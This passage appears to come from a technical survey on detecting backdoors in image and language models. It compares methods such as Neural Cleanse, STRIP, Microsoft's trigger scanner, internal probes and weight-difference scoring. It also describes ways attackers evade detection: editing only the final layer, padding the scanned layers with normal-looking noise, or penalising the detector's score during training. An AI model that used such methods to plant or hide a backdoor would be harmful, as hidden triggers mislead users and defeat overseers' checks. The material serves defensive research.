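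If an interceptor altered the file, a camera maker can scan the download before installing it. The poor results for Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning against subnet replacement apply directly to this case. If the weights changed only in memory, the defender would have to copy them from there and scan the copy.

Running Neural Cleanse is rarely worthwhile if a trusted digest exists, because it has to solve a separate search problem for each class (1,000 for ImageNet) and its result is only a statistical judgement. STRIP runs whenever the model does, so it doesn't matter when the attacker changed the weights.

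### Triggers that nobody planted

When Qi and colleagues applied the bird-like pattern from the altered network to the clean one, it worked about as well, so Neural Cleanse had found a weakness that existed before the attack. Patterns that act like triggers in models nobody has tampered with are called natural backdoors. Reese and colleagues explain that models learn misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass.

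Natural backdoors, which nobody planted, are common. Tao, Cheng and colleagues examined 54 clean models from trusted sources and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model (*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, 2024). In a VGG-16 network from the official website of the AI library PyTorch, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the network give one chosen answer for 93.82% of 50,000 test images. A deliberately planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" caused errors on 90% of the test reviews.

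A method that looks for unusually small patterns will flag some clean models. These false alarms matter because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoors but flags 5% of clean models. It will flag 9 backdoored models and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

Trying a suspicious pattern on another model can help distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural one. Tao and colleagues trained three networks on different random selections from the same data. Patterns found in one network worked on 81% to 96% of the images when applied to the others, which suggests that natural backdoors come largely from the data. A planted trigger should have much less effect on a network that the attacker never touched. The test requires a second model trained on similar data, and it would miss a planted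 trigger that also exploits a natural weakness.

An attacker could also use a natural backdoor without changing the model at all, so the digest would still match. The usual defences would help little. When set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP had a miss rate below 20% for only 4 of 20 models, even with the simplest kind of natural trigger. Fine-pruning hardly weakened natural backdoors. Retraining a model on images with the natural triggers and correct labels worked better. In one network, it reduced the success rate of patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by two points, but it had no effect on triggers that combined two ordinary images.

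### Getting a language model to reveal its trigger

Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, but they describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models. A program can adjust a pixel gradually, but it has to replace a whole token at once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that gradient-based searches in one competition achieved a recall of only about 0.16 out of 1, similar to choosing sentences at random.

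A scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 narrows the search by using the model's memory. It works in three steps:

1. The program gives the model the opening markers of its chat format, without a question. The model then tends to produce fragments of text that it memorised in training, which may include poisoned examples and their trigger.
2. The program picks out suspicious strings from these fragments.
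3. It puts each string into prompts, scores how strongly the string draws the model's attention away from the other words and how predictable it makes the answer, and returns a ranked list.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. According to Khilar, the method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and warns that it works less well when the backdoor produces varied output such as insecure code.

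The first step may fail if the trigger is a theme instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This search was weaker than Microsoft's, which uses 510 settings for generating text.

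Backdoors made by editing weights directly are likely to be a larger blind spot. Microsoft's test backdoors came from training on poisoned examples, which the model can memorise, but an edited model may never have trained on any. The attention signal may be missing too. In most of Liu and colleagues' sessions, the AI editor changed the last feed-forward layer. That layer comes after all the attention layers, so the edited model's attention on any given text is identical to the clean model's.

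A partly correct guess at the trigger would not reveal much. The edited models called 98.4% of positive reviews negative when the prompt ended with the trigger, a single § sign, but at most 9.4% when it contained something close to the trigger. The trigger would also make the answer more predictable, but a scanner could detect this only by trying the right string.

Approximate triggers caused more errors on unfamiliar text. When the editor had worked only with short business reviews, the worst-case increase in each model's error rate on longer film reviews averaged 9.9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing approximate triggers on varied texts and counting the errors for each class separately. These tests could expose a careless edit, but the tester still needs some idea of what the trigger looks like.

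### Probes inside the model

Other methods look for a backdoor in the numbers a model computes while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments on models with one and eight billion weights, in which a trigger made the model continue an English text in French or German. The experiments used sparse autoencoders, which break the model's internal numbers down into many features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

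Those features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off some features in the model's main internal state did suppress the change of language, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. This could help someone study or disable a known backdoor. But the researchers found the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

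A method called *Watch the Weights* gets its probes from the difference between a model's weights and those of the model it came from. Khilar reports that it flagged 56% to 100% of prompts containing a trigger and at most 1% of other prompts. The method can only detect behaviours that appear in the data used to calibrate it.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

The user of a fine-tuned model often has no digest to check it against but can obtain the public model it is based on. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows every change. Most of the difference comes from the legitimate fine-tuning, and the user has to find any backdoor in the rest.

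Khilar does this without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, a program calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. It does the same for at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the base model, and converts the suspect's result into a standard score:

$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $s_t$ is the result for token $t$ in the suspect model, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of that result across the clean versions. The program discards punctuation and short fragments, then returns the token with the highest score. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from 49,152 possibilities.

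The method needs the clean versions because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean versions correlated at 0.78, and without the standard scores the method found nothing. With them, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In a separate detection test, it flagged none of six clean models.

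Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. One attack trained the backdoor without changing the scanned layers or some later ones, then added random changes of a normal size to those layers. The other added the method's score to the training objective as a penalty. In both cases, the program no longer identified the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time. The experiments used an artificial task and models with at most about half a billion weights.

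All these backdoors came from training. An edit to the last block would not change the early layers that the program reads. Reading every layer might help, but in a large fine-tuned model a small edit is hard to distinguish from the legitimate changes. Khilar cites a related approach that classifies small add-on sets of weights as clean or poisoned. Its score fell from a perfect 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

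### A scanner tested on edited weights

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* reports one of the few tests of a scanner on directly edited language models. The scanner doesn't need a model's base version, but can compare the two if the base is available. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, checks the model's internal numbers for anomalies, and searches the output for suspicious actions such as downloading a file or starting a program. It then classifies the model as backdoored, suspicious or clean.

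In a collection of 22 models, the scanner labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A "backdoored" label was therefore informative, but the scanner never labeled a model clean. The lack of false "backdoored" labels is weak evidence, since a scanner that mislabels up to about 16% of clean models as "backdoored" could plausibly make no such errors on 17 of them. The developer had also refined the scanner's rules using models from the same collection, so it may do worse on new ones.

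The scanner's design suggests other blind spots. A trigger made of common words might not be among the tokens it tries. A backdoor that only changes a review from positive to negative would not produce the kind of action that leads to the strongest verdict.

Comparing the edited models with their originals showed clearly that the weights had changed, but not whether the changes had created a backdoor. One edit to Phi-2 changed about 0.0002% of its 2.78 billion weights, and the most heavily altered row of weights was 226 standard deviations from the average change. But two other edited models had rows at 105 and 92 standard deviations, even though their intended backdoors did not work when tested. Harmless fine-tuning also caused anomalies.

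Repair was also unreliable here. Removing the 1% of selected rows that were least active on clean text stopped the backdoor in a Llama model but not in Phi-2. Rounding the weights to four bits stopped every working backdoor that the paper reports testing this way, but the test did not establish whether the models remained useful.

| Method | What the defender needs | How the backdoors got in | Detected | False alarms |
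|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The suspect model | Training | 36 of 41 models | None |
| Khilar | Its base and five clean versions | Training | 14 of 14 triggers | 0 of 6 models, in a separate test |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | The suspect model | Direct editing | 4 of 5 models | 0 of 17, but all 17 "suspicious" |

Even better scanners may miss some backdoors. According to Khilar, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can build certain two-layer networks with backdoors that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that the attacker constructs the network and that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, so it does not show that edits to an existing language model are undetectable.
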